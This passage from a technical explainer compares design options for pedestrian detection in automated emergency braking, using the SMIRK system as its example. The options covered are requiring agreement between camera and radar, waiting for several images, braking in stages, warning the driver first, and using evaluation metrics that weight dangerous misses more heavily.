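| Rule for braking | Pedestrians missed | Harmless objects that trigger braking |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must agree | 4.9% | 0.01% |
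| Either sensor is enough | 0.06% | 2% |

Requiring agreement reduces ghost braking and increases misses, as raising the threshold does, but with a much better trade-off. In this example, ghost braking falls to a hundredth of the camera's rate, while misses rise by less than two thirds. SMIRK brakes only if the radar, the camera network and the rejection check all agree, so a mistake by any one of them can cause a miss.

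Vaicenavicius and colleagues point out that physics can support the assumption that camera and lidar errors are independent. Lighting determines what a camera records but should hardly affect a lidar, so once analysts account for the weather and the layout of the scene, the remaining errors should be at most weakly related. In *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, Si, Krini and colleagues give the example of a tunnel entrance, where the change in light blinds the camera but a lidar can still detect objects.

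Using both sensors requires extra hardware and creates new ways to miss a pedestrian whom only one of them can detect. Tests also have to represent both sensors realistically. SMIRK's simulator gave all pedestrians one simple radar signature and all shapes another, so its results provide little evidence of how well a real radar would tell them apart.

### Waiting for more images

Si and colleagues calculate that accepting an object found in at least two of three images raises the detection rate from 90.2% to 97.3%. They assume that the images are independent, and they wrongly treat average precision, which summarises performance over all thresholds, as the probability of detecting a pedestrian in one image. The 97.3% therefore illustrates how voting works but is not a forecast.

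Waiting for a third consecutive image also delays braking. At 10 images a second, the delay is 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 70 km/h travels 3.9 metres. A car that could just have stopped in time by braking at the first image would then hit the pedestrian at about 30 km/h. At 30 images a second, the delay is only 0.07 seconds and the impact speed is 17 km/h, but images taken closer together are more alike, so three of them provide less independent evidence.

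### Braking in stages and warning first

The car can start braking while it gathers more evidence and release the brakes if the evidence disappears. SMIRK always brakes fully, but the same example shows what braking in stages could achieve. The table is based on the assumptions that the brakes respond at once and that a following driver reacts after 1.5 seconds.

| Braking during the 0.2-second check | Impact with a real pedestrian | Speed lost for a ghost | Gap lost by the follower |
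|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 km/h | none | none |
| 3 m/s² | 24 km/h | 0.6 m/s | 0.9 m |
| 9 m/s² | car stops in time | 1.8 m/s | 2.7 m |

Gentle braking during the check protects the pedestrian only slightly better than waiting. Full braking protects her completely, and the follower loses less than three metres of gap, provided the function releases the brakes after 0.2 seconds. A short burst of full braking therefore seems the better design for a car with belted occupants, although it would not suit a bus with standing passengers. Real brakes need time to build up force, which reduces both the benefit and the harm.

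If the detector reports the ghost in every image, staging helps only when a different sensor contradicts the detection or a limit on braking authority applies.

Developers can also set a lower threshold for warning the driver than for braking. A false warning rarely hurts anyone, so by the rule p > F / (F + M) weaker evidence can justify it. A driver may need 1.5 seconds to react, so the warning has to come early, when the object is still far away and the detector is usually less certain. But drivers who hear many false warnings may start to ignore warnings. SMIRK cannot use this option because it has no interface with the driver.

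### Metrics that count dangerous errors more

Developers use a single score to choose among trained models, and the usual scores don't measure danger. By default, SMIRK's detection software gives 10% of the weight to average precision with a loose standard for how well boxes must fit, and 90% to an average that includes stricter standards. Borg and colleagues used only the loose standard because it is easier to interpret. Within 80 metres, the rejection check lowered this score only from 0.9945 to 0.988, although misses rose fourteenfold. A model selected this way could score very well on average but still be dangerous for one group of people.

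Several recent papers propose scores that weight errors by their consequences. *EPSM* (2025) weights a missed object by its TTC and how severe a collision would be. For pedestrians, it estimates the probability of death from the car's speed and the pedestrian's age. A missed pedestrian crossing ahead therefore counts much more than a missed car behind that is driving away. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) also considers how long the detector takes to find an object. If it takes longer than the car needs for an emergency stop, the timing part of the score falls to zero.

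TTC assumes that everyone keeps their present course, but pedestrians often change theirs. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore accounts for the uncertainty in their movements and provides a dataset in which each object is labelled by how important it is to detect.

The most relevant proposal for the threshold is *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026), because it measures both kinds of error by the braking they require. False Speed Reduction measures the unnecessary braking caused by persistent false positives, and Maximum Deceleration Rate measures the hardest braking needed to avoid a collision after a missed detection. In one example, the required braking stayed between 0.2 and 1.6 m/s² in each image, which is mild. But if the error lasts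 three seconds, braking at even 1 m/s² cuts the car's speed by 3 m/s, and a following driver who brakes equally hard 1.5 seconds later loses 4.5 metres of the gap.

Expressing both errors as braking makes them easier to compare, but not equally harmful. To set a threshold from these scores, developers would still need the hazard analysis's estimates of exposure (how often another vehicle is close behind) and controllability (how many drivers can avoid harm).
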